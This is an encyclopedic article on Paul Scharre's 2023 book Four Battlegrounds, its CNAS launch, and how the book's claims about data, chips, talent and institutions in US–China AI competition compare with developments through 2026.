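# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds and its launch at the Center for a New American Security, 2023

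## The launch on 28 February 2023 and the book behind it

*Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier. It is about how countries, chiefly the United States and China, compete to gain power from artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre argues that four things will decide that contest: data, computing power, talent, and the institutions that put the other three to use. He works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence and foreign policy. CNAS held an online launch for the book on 28 February 2023, which the bookseller Magers & Quinn also lists as the publication date.

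### The event

The launch ran from 4:30 to 5:30 pm Eastern time, according to CNAS's *Virtual Book Launch* (2023). Scharre, then the think tank's vice president and director of studies, was the speaker. Bob Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the introduction, and Jeanne Whalen, a global business reporter at The Washington Post, moderated.

Work had run the Pentagon's daily business as deputy secretary of defence. He served under three defence secretaries, from May 2014 to July 2017, and was also vice chairman of the National Security Commission on AI, according to *Robert Work*, a speaker's biography from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). His CNAS profile, *Robert O. Work*, links him above all with the "Third Offset Strategy", a Pentagon effort to restore the American lead over rivals in conventional forces. He had been chief executive of CNAS before becoming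 deputy secretary and returned as a fellow afterwards (CNAS 2017). Two of the three people on the programme were therefore CNAS colleagues who had both worked at the Pentagon, so any hard questioning would have fallen to Whalen.

CNAS streamed the hour-long launch as video. A copy on the mirror site Clip.Africa, titled *book launch for four battlegrounds*, runs 1:00:41, which fits the schedule, and has no captions. The event page has no transcript. The launch did not appear on CNAS Live, CNAS's podcast of public event recordings, which had no episodes between March 2021 and August 2023. The public written record covers the participants and the subject, but not the discussion.

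Scharre's arguments at the time are easy to find elsewhere, because he gave a series of interviews about the book to other outlets between February and June 2023. Politico published one on the day of the launch. CNAS's notices *Power in the Age of AI* (2023) and *When it Comes to the Dangers of AI, Surveillance Poses More Risk* (2023) point to a NonZero podcast episode the same day and an NPR interview two days later. The fullest in print is a podcast transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*. These interviews are good evidence of what Scharre thought in early 2023, but not of what he told Whalen.

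### How Scharre came to write it

Scharre earned a physics degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 2001 and a master's in political economy and public policy there in 2006, according to WashU's alumni profile. He later earned a doctorate in war studies at King's College London. In the Army, he led a special operations reconnaissance team in the 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023).

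Scharre traces his interest in military robots to Iraq in 2007, when he and other soldiers came across a roadside bomb. He told TIME that he had expected a technician in a heavy protective suit to walk out to it. A small robot rolled up instead. "The lightbulb went on in my head," he said in the Politico interview, Berg's *'Four Battlegrounds' Shaping the U.S. and China's AI Race* (2023). He was drawn to the idea that a machine could take the place of a person in danger.

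He carried the idea into the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where one of his first projects looked at using robots to put distance between troops and threats. He later led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He left government in 2013 and joined CNAS the following year. He took over its technology and national security programme in 2017 and became director of studies in April 2021, in charge of the research agenda, publications and research staff (CNAS, 2021).

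His first book, *Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, came out in 2018 and was about weapons, drones in particular. In the publicity for a talk that May, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asks about a weapon that can find the enemy and attack "without asking for permission". The book won the 2019 Colby Award, and Bill Gates named it one of his five best books of the year. Scharre told Berg that by the time he finished *Army of None*, he already had the next book in mind. Its subject was much wider and included economies, surveillance and propaganda as well as armed forces.

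Scharre told WashU that he meant the new book as a "blueprint" for keeping the United States in the lead, and that he wanted AI to develop in a way consistent with democratic values. This aim may have influenced the book's forecasts, since someone who wants a government to act has reason to stress both that its lead is real and that it could be lost.

### The moment, and the terms it requires

The book came out three months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Three days after the launch, Scott and Iyengar (2023) quoted Scharre in a Foreign Policy article, *What the ChatGPT Moment Means for U.S.-China Tech Competition*. He expected Chinese companies to have trouble using such systems without violating censorship rules. Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, had been trained partly on English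 text from Wikipedia and Reddit, both of which China blocks. He also expected Beijing to use the technology for propaganda.

Systems of this kind are built with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Scharre explained the difference to the Council on Foreign Relations with the example of an airliner's autopilot, an older kind of system that follows rules for how the aircraft has to behave. Nobody could write such rules for recognising a face or continuing a paragraph, so engineers collect examples, and the software learns rules from them in a form that people cannot easily read.

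The process is called training. Most modern systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train a network to recognise tanks, engineers feed a photograph through it, measure how far the output is from the correct label, and shift every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this for every photograph in the collection, often several times over. With a chatbot, the example is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the word that comes next. "Deep" learning refers to networks with many layers of this arithmetic.

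All of this takes an enormous number of calculations, and the number grows with both the size of the network and the amount of data. People in the industry call the computing power needed to train and run a system "compute", and it comes mostly from graphics processing units, or GPUs. Chip designers first made GPUs to draw images on screens, which takes many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Training a neural network takes the same kind of calculations. According to Scharre, a model like ChatGPT needed thousands of GPUs running for weeks at a time. In his account, a country without access to such chips could not compete at the top end, even if it had good researchers and plenty of data.

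Scharre described the AI of early 2023 as narrow. It could generate images, write text or identify objects in video, often better than people could, but it lacked the human ability to learn a wide range of tasks. His claims about national power depended on narrow systems spreading into many jobs, not on machines that match people at everything.

### AI as another industrial revolution

The book's main analogy compares AI to earlier "general-purpose" technologies, which is what economists call technologies used across most of an economy. Scharre's examples are electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI belongs on the list, and he inferred its consequences from the history of industrialisation.

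Britain and Germany industrialised faster than other countries and pulled ahead, first in wealth and then in military strength. Russia industrialised slowly and had fallen far behind them by the end of the nineteenth century. The sources of power also changed. Coal and steel output became a measure of what a country could do, and governments became willing to go to war over oil. If AI is a similar technology, it should raise productivity, speed up science and change military power, countries that are slow to adopt it should fall behind as Russia did, and its inputs should come to matter as coal and oil did.

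Scharre also applied the comparison to war. Machine guns, railways, submarines and aircraft raised the physical destructiveness of war in the first half of the twentieth century. He expected AI to change the mental side of war in a similar way, by letting armed forces make sense of more information and decide faster.

"It's a hypothesis", Scharre said of the claim that AI would have effects on that scale. CNAS was less careful in marketing his book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and wrote without qualification in the second sentence of its summary that "A new industrial revolution has begun". Scharre should be held to the hedged version, which evidence could support or undermine by showing whether productivity, science and military strength shift towards the countries that adopt AI well.

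James Lindsay, who hosted the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, asked Scharre what it would mean to win a race in which technology leaks across borders and companies that once led their fields, such as Polaroid and Kodak, lose their place to newcomers. Scharre replied that disruptive change is "merciless" to companies and countries that fail to adapt, and that leading in a technology is not enough because a country also has to work out how best to use it. He had already acknowledged that China was in many cases only months behind the most advanced American work.

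This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the analogy supports. Britain's advantage over Russia came from having factories, railways and people who could run them, not from keeping the steam engine secret. If AI spreads as easily as Scharre says, a lead of a few months in the laboratory gives little advantage by itself, and it is more useful to compare how fast countries put a shared technology to work. The gap between Russia and its rivals opened over decades, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI would shift power in five years or in fifty.

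### From the analogy to the four battlegrounds

Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that machine learning has three technical inputs: data, computing hardware and training algorithms. He left algorithms off his list of battlegrounds because they are very hard to control. Rivals can copy them, so a lasting technical advantage has to come from data or hardware. His other two battlegrounds are talent, because AI researchers are scarce and countries compete for them, and institutions, the organisations that turn data, hardware and talent into useful applications. The CNAS summary calls institutions "maybe the most critical" battleground.

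The argument depends heavily on the step about algorithms. If a company or government kept an important training method to itself for years, algorithms would belong on the list as a fifth entry.

The book itself is broader than its title. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) has 473 numbered pages, 143 of them given over to references, and 35 chapters in eight parts:

| Part | Number of chapters | Two of the chapter titles |
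|---|---|---|
| Power | 5 | "Talent", "Compute" |
| Competition | 4 | "Sputnik moment", "Maven" |
| Repression | 5 | "Panopticon", "Sharp eyes" |
| Truth | 4 | "Bot wars", "Disinformation" |
| Rift | 3 | "Stranglehold", "Fusion" |
| Revolution | 6 | "Disruption", "Project Voltron" |
| Alchemy | 4 | "Race to the bottom", "Poison" |
| Fire | 4 | "Restraint", "Battlefield singularity" |

Only the first part covers the four battlegrounds one by one. Most of the remaining thirty chapters are about what governments, armed forces and companies do with AI once they have it, including Chinese surveillance, online disinformation, the Pentagon's troubles buying software, and Maven, a military AI project that Google dropped. The last two parts discuss whether anyone can control such systems, a concern that conflicts with the book's advice to move quickly.

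Much of the material is reporting. Scharre visited companies in what China calls its "National Team" for AI, interviewed Pentagon leaders and toured the Defense Department's offices in Silicon Valley. He found considerable friction between the American military and the technology companies, and concluded that such friction is unavoidable in a democracy but also helps it resist autocracy. In his *Book Review* (2023), written for the US Army War College that October, the security consultant Robert Bunker called the book "tightly structured" and recommended it to military and policy professionals as after-hours reading.

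WashU interpreted the book as finding the United States and China at parity overall. Scharre, however, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the popular belief in a Chinese advantage in data was mistaken, and that the United States had a huge advantage in two areas, hardware and talent.

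## Data and computing power, from the claims of 2023 to 2026

### Why population does not decide who has the data

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre disputed the popular belief that China had an advantage in data. China had more internet users than the United States or Europe and a government with few limits on what it could collect, which was expected to give its companies more examples to train on. Scharre argued that the relevant count was each company's users worldwide, because companies train AI systems and collect data from their own users, wherever they live. Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users worldwide. WeChat, China's main messaging app, had 1.2 billion, and apart from TikTok, Chinese companies had struggled to break into foreign markets.

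He also doubted that Chinese companies were as free to collect data as the Chinese state. The Communist Party had been tightening consumer privacy rules, partly after a series of data scandals and partly, he thought, because it did not want anyone else to have its spying powers. The United States had no federal privacy law, and Americans had mostly let companies collect whatever data they wanted.

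His most important point was that data for one task is rarely useful for another. Oil can fuel any engine, but pictures of Chinese faces are of little use to software that has to recognise other faces, and no use to an AI fighter pilot. The summary of Scharre's book calls data "a vital resource like coal or oil", which fits poorly with this point.

A case in the book supports the interview. According to the excerpt *How AI became 'the autocrat's new toolkit'* (Scharre, 2023), Zimbabwe signed a deal in 2018 with the Chinese company CloudWalk for a national facial recognition system and agreed to let CloudWalk send data on millions of faces back to China. CloudWalk wanted African faces because its software had been trained on Asian ones and worked less well on darker skin. It could fill that gap through a sale abroad, but not with more faces from China.

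Scharre was right that population would matter little, but his own measure, a company's number of users, has not mattered much either. Chatbots learn mostly from text that anyone can collect, as Baidu did for Ernie. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) describes a December 2026 ranking of general models in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held nearly all of the top ten places. Anthropic and OpenAI started without a social network or video site to draw data from.

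### Surveillance and its export

China does have unusually large amounts of some kinds of data, such as camera footage. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that half of the world's 1 billion surveillance cameras were in China. The authorities were using AI to recognise people by face, voice and way of walking, and were combining the results with biometric records and phone locations.

Sheena Greitens, a professor at the University of Texas, counted at least 80 countries using Chinese surveillance and policing technology, and her count is the source of the figure Scharre gave in interviews. Ecuador built a network of over 4,000 cameras with Huawei and a Chinese state company. Huawei claimed "safe city" projects in 700 cities across more than 100 countries.

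These counts are a better measure of sales than of repression. Germany, France and Italy are among the buyers in Scharre's lists, and he cited a Carnegie Endowment index in which 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance. IBM, Palantir and Cisco had also sold such systems abroad. Scharre distinguished democratic from repressive use by the safeguards around the technology. When American border officers scanned his face at Dulles airport, a screen showed how long they would keep the data, and he could have read about the system in a newspaper or challenged it in court.

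This is why the spread of Chinese laws and norms troubled Scharre more than the hardware. He called them the "social software" that sits on top of the hardware in a Business Insider interview about the book, *The Next World Power Will Be the First to Harness the Power* (Tangalakais-Lippert, 2023). Freedom House, an American group that tracks political rights, had found that China held training sessions on internet and information policy with over thirty countries. Restrictive media and cybersecurity laws followed soon after Chinese engagement in Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam.

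The order of events doesn't prove that China caused those laws, since a government that already wants to control its press has good reason to accept the invitation. Scharre partly conceded this, writing that China was not forcing its model on an unwilling world. He wanted democracies to offer alternative rules for facial recognition, and admitted that they did not yet have any.

### The chip supply chain

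Scharre saw computing power as China's real weakness. Making an advanced AI chip depends on several countries. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a factory then prints the design onto silicon. In 2023 factories in Taiwan made 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Those factories rely on specialised chipmaking equipment, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held 90 percent of that market. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the pattern onto the silicon with light of very short wavelength. ASML, a Dutch company, made all of them.

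China imported over $400 billion of chips a year and made none of the most advanced ones. The United States did not make them either, but manufacturers elsewhere used American technology to do so, and Washington applies its export rules to goods made abroad with that technology. In 2020 it used these rules to cut Huawei off from advanced chips, which crippled the company's 5G business. In October 2022 it applied the same method to China as a whole.

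The October 2022 controls included bans on chips and chipmaking equipment. They were meant to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models, the most capable of their time, and to stop China from making replacements for the banned chips.

The arrangement also had weak points. The equipment ban depended on Japan and the Netherlands maintaining it with the United States. And Taiwan, whose place in the market Scharre had compared to Saudi Arabia's, faces a pledge from Beijing to absorb it, by force if necessary.

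### Why Scharre had "some concerns"

Scharre fully supported only half of this policy, the equipment controls, which he called the linchpin and a good move. He told Lindsay that he had "some concerns about the chip restrictions themselves" but did not give his reasons in the interview. He had already published some in January in Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), where he called the new policy "a mistake", and he set them out again in April in TIME's *To Stay Ahead of China in AI* (Scharre, 2023).

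His main concern was that the ban would weaken American leverage. As long as Chinese companies bought chips made with American technology, Washington could threaten to cut them off, as it had done with Huawei. Once China lost its supply, it would have less to fear and more reason to build its own chips. Foreign chipmakers would want to design American technology out of their products so that they could keep selling to the enormous Chinese market. Chinese data centres would turn to domestic suppliers as more reliable, and their orders would pay for better Chinese chips. He also expected the ban to cover more chips over time, because the performance limit was fixed while chips kept improving. He proposed selling to commercial companies, refusing military users and human rights abusers, and keeping the threat of a wider cutoff in reserve.

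This fits with his support for the equipment controls, because China has to keep buying advanced chips if it cannot make them. But chips go on working after the supply stops, so a company that has already bought enough of them can ignore the threat of a cutoff. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the government had also changed its aim in September 2022, when National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan announced that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead. Someone who expects the next few years to decide the contest will prefer Sullivan's policy, but there is more reason to prefer Scharre's if the contest will last for decades.

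### The controls from 2022 to November 2026

Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to join the US controls on chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened the chip limits that October, after Nvidia had designed products for China that stayed just below them. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

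In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted certain security measures. Most of the rule never took effect. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

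China then showed that it held a choke point as well. In September 2025 BIS's Affiliates Rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. In October China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In the interview, Scharre describes leverage over China in the supply chain, but none that China holds. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure, and the American suspension was to last until 9 November 2026, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Such sales would come close to the dependence that Scharre had recommended.

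None of these measures dealt directly with renting chips. A data centre in Malaysia could import American chips and sell time on them to a company in Beijing without any chip entering China. According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. One Nvidia H100, a design from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than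 the thousands of chips that Scharre said ChatGPT needed. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days, to obtain a licence, so measurements from December 2026 can't show whether the new rule works.

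### Ways around the controls

In 2023, Lindsay asked about smuggling through front companies and back channels, and Scharre replied that the effect of the controls "remains an open question" before turning to the equipment ban. The size of the smuggling trade is hard to know, but in November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

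Distillation is a way around chip controls. Developers send large numbers of questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and train a weaker "student" on its answers. The student learns to imitate results that the teacher's developers reached through expensive training, and its own developers need only the answers, which any customer can buy. In the War on the Rocks article *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) called distillation a major driver of China's progress and concluded that chip controls alone could no longer preserve the American lead.

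His main example overstates the saving. He compared a $600 Stanford project of 2023 with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford researchers started from Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a capable model, but somebody still has to pay for that model. It also does little to help a developer overtake the model that supplies the answers. Qi writes that American companies are now trying to limit this kind of copying, which would force developers trying to catch up with them to rely more on their own data, computing power and training methods.

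China's slowest way around the export controls is to make its own chips and, eventually, the machines that make them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had apparently built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, on which ASML had a monopoly. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. In a commentary that CNAS published that week, three of its researchers described a loophole in the controls that was helping China produce chips. In mid-2026 Congress was considering a bill to tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment together with allies.

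Scharre said in 2023 that China would have "a real challenge" to develop the technology at home. The report suggests that China has begun to meet that challenge, though a working prototype is a long way from a factory that makes millions of chips with few defects.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since Scharre put the gap at a few months, researchers have measured it in two ways. Some estimate how long Chinese developers take to match an American model. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did it for one Chinese model in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Others compare test scores at a given moment. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports such a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily makes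 one in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Period | What the figure compares | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best downloadable and best closed models, Epoch's index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months | NIST |
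| June 2026 | Chinese and US models, test performance | 6 percent | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| October 2026 | Top Chinese and US models, test performance | about 3 percent | China Daily |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 18 points (47 against 65) | Qi |

The four-month figure is only a rough guide to China, because it compares models whose weights anyone can download with models that companies keep private. Chinese companies make many of the strongest downloadable models.

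The figures in percent and points seem to show China nearly catching up by October and then falling far behind within two months. Most of that swing may come from the tests. Scores bunch together when the best models can answer nearly everything, so a small gap can mean that a test has become too easy. At the end of October the testing company Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions to its index. The same Kimi model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the change was fair because what matters now is whether a model can do long, difficult work by itself. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller gap on the index, 11 or 12 points, which would still be a clear American lead.

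In July, the verdict on an earlier version, Kimi K3, also depended on the test. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The British and American governments then tested its ability to attack computer systems (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). It scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

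The claim "only months behind" has therefore held up, though seven or eight months is a better summary than "a few". The lag may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, and blamed export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

### Whether the controls worked

Scharre's other statement, that China could not compete at the frontier without the chips, is harder to judge because Chinese companies never had to do without them. They had chips bought before the bans, chips the rules still allowed, chips rented abroad and a growing domestic supply, though fewer in total than American companies had. They competed closely enough to alarm Silicon Valley, and restricted access did not prevent them from competing if that means staying within a year of the leaders. But they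 had not taken the lead by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 until then was American, and the December 2026 ranking has no Chinese company in the top ten.

That record is the best evidence that the controls worked. China has strong researchers and efficient training methods, and Qi credits its companies with coming close to the American leaders on far less computing power. A shortage of chips would explain why they did not overtake the Americans. The new remote-access rule also suggests a shortage, since BIS would have had little reason to write it if Chinese companies could get enough computing power at home.

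The gap shrank while the controls were in force, which is evidence against them. The American lead on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as finding the gap largely closed. Other American advantages, including talent and $285.9 billion of private investment in AI, could also account for the lead. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it doesn't show what the gap was before them. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say by how many months.

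Scharre's fear that export controls would speed up China's independence in chipmaking looks reasonable after the lithography report. But China had wanted its own chip industry before the controls of October 2022, and US restrictions on Huawei in 2020 had given it a strong reason to hurry.

In 2023 Scharre also told Lindsay that on many measures China might be on track to overtake the United States within a decade, and that he took seriously Beijing's stated aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. For frontier models, that looked more plausible in July 2026 than it does in December. To overtake the leader, a developer must do something the leader has not yet done, which it cannot learn through distillation, and the new rule threatens access to the rented chips that might have made the attempt possible. Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement, in which companies use their current models to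 build the next ones, is now also a factor. If that is right, a seven-month lead matters more than it did in 2023, because the leader can spend those months improving faster.

However, a country can lead in AI without having the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of the constraints on them and partly because Beijing wants them to.

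## Talent and institutions, from the claims of 2023 to 2026

Whichever race a country enters, it needs people who can build AI and organisations that can use it, the last two of Scharre's battlegrounds.

### Where the talent figures come from

Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that over half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school. Of those who took a doctorate there, 90 percent stayed.

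The first figure probably comes from MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), a study from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. The researchers sampled people with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and looked up where each had studied and worked. Among those with a first degree from China, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed.

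The second figure matches a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which examined the careers of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. About 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and the rate for Chinese graduates was higher. Five years after graduating, 91 percent of the Chinese graduates were still in the country, according to CSET.

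The second figure is solid, but MacroPolo's study doesn't quite support the first. It counted only people who had published at a top conference, so it would leave out a brilliant student who joined a company in Hangzhou and never published. If American graduate schools are especially good at producing published researchers, the sample contains too many people who attended them.

Taken at face value, Scharre's figures mean that at least 50 of every 100 top Chinese undergraduates leave for the United States. If all 50 took doctorates and 90 percent of them stayed, about 45 would remain there. But many students take only a master's degree. American universities award foreign students about 44,000 master's degrees a year in AI-related fields and only 3,000 doctorates, and CSET found no data on where master's graduates go. If half of the 50 took doctorates, only 22 or 23 of those graduates would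 stay at the 90 percent rate. The total would be below 45 unless the other students stayed just as often.

### Returning researchers and the case for screening

Lindsay raised the common objection that Chinese scientists train in the United States and their knowledge then reaches China, even if they never move back. Scharre agreed that this was a problem. In his TIME article, he estimated that the Chinese government had over 200 programmes to recruit from some 400,000 Chinese scientists abroad. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, also paid the chair of Harvard's chemistry department $50,000 a month. In 2021 a jury convicted him of tax fraud and of lying to federal authorities about the money.

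Scharre wanted stricter visa screening and more investigations, but he thought cutting off the flow of students would be one of the biggest mistakes the United States could make. A country of 330 million people could not match one of 1.4 billion with homegrown talent, but it could if it recruited from the world's 8 billion.

MacroPolo's data suggests that if the United States had withdrawn visas only from Chinese students, and all of them had gone home, it would have lost 32 percent of its top AI students, and the number in China would have more than tripled.

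Screening solves less of the problem than Scharre suggested. The Harvard professor, Charles Lieber, was American, so no visa officer would have stopped him. Screening also works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A War on the Rocks article points out that laboratory techniques require tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone and which scientists who stay abroad do not pass on. A new method for training a chatbot, however, may be short enough to email. Still, someone who carries home one method takes far less than someone who moves home and invents many more, which supports Scharre's view that the United States gained on balance.

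### Who stayed and who no longer comes

Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the MacroPolo study, went back to its data six years later. The sample included exactly 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

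Scharre's claim that they stay has therefore held up, despite years of tension between the two countries. But China gained more from the ten who left than one would expect from their number. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

Scharre's claim that over half of researchers with Chinese first degrees go to the United States for further study no longer holds. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70 percent of them were in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. About three-fifths had stayed in China for further study, so at most about 40 percent went abroad for it, some of them to countries other than the United States.

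Chinese institutions' share of top AI researchers was already growing before Scharre's book came out. It rose from 11 to 28 percent between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. China was also educating more of these researchers, producing 47 percent of top AI talent by 2022 compared with 18 percent for the United States, according to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*. Counts based on conference papers may miss some staff at leading American companies, which keep much of their best work private, but that is unlikely to explain a change this large.

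American policy is part of the reason. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa restrictions and long delays from 2018, talk of banning all Chinese students, and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of Chinese university researchers said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy.

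Scharre had advised the government to expand skilled immigration, but policy became less predictable in 2025. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. In August, Trump said that the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students. In September, he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, though later guidance exempted most graduates already in the country.

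These measures can't explain the 2025 figures, because researchers who published that year had chosen their graduate schools long before. China's progress probably matters more. Ten years ago, an ambitious researcher had few chances to do leading work in China, but now several Chinese companies train models close to the frontier. The United States could repair its visa system and still attract a smaller share than it did in 2019. Many researchers have already settled there, but fewer of the next generation are joining them.

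### The lesson of the aircraft carrier

Scharre's fourth battleground, institutions, covers governments, companies, universities and laboratories, and the links between them. He explained its importance with the history of naval aviation. Americans invented the aeroplane, but this gave the United States no meaningful advantage by the Second World War, because every industrial power had aircraft by then. The armed forces that worked out how to use aircraft gained the advantage.

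Britain built aircraft carriers first, Scharre said in Tech Transformed's *Power in the Age of AI with Author Paul Scharre* (2023), a podcast about technology in government. The United States and Japan then overtook it. Britain had the same technology, but its armed services quarrelled over who should be responsible for air power, and the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period.

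The comparison is useful because the three countries had similar aircraft, so a difference in technology can't explain the result. It is less useful for prediction, because historians already know which navies won, and it is much easier to find the harmful quarrel afterwards than to say in advance which of many quarrels will matter. Scharre did not think either side had better institutions in 2023. He described China's system for buying military technology as "sclerotic and broken and flawed", much like the American one.

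Scharre's claim about institutions was also more qualified than the one in the CNAS summary. When the podcast's hosts asked whether institutions mattered most, he replied that all four battlegrounds were important, and that institutions came first "if you want military advantage".

### Red tape and Project Maven

Scharre argued that AI was difficult for the Pentagon because it came from the commercial sector. Stealth aircraft came out of secret defence laboratories, and the United States had them long before its rivals. With AI, both the American and Chinese armed forces have to bring in technology from companies that mostly serve other customers.

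American purchasing rules made this especially hard for small companies. Scharre interviewed people at a start-up that was among the first to use deep learning to identify objects in synthetic aperture radar images, which are made from radio waves. One of its first hires had to be a compliance officer, when it needed engineers. It eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, a large defence contractor that could handle the paperwork. The Pentagon got the technology, but its established suppliers had one fewer potential competitor.

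The Pentagon had tried to get around its own rules with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), an outpost in Silicon Valley. DIU brought in some new companies but had trouble spreading their products across an organisation with a budget of about $800 billion. China set up a similar group in Shenzhen, which Chinese commentators called "China's DIU". The Chinese government could also influence companies because it was a much bigger customer. Executives at iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company, told Scharre that about half of its revenue came from the government.

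American companies could also refuse military work. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to identify objects in drone video. When Google's role became public, employees protested in an open letter, and the company discontinued its work on the project. Amazon and Microsoft employees also protested against military work. Scharre said that military leaders "panicked" about losing access to AI while Chinese companies could not refuse.

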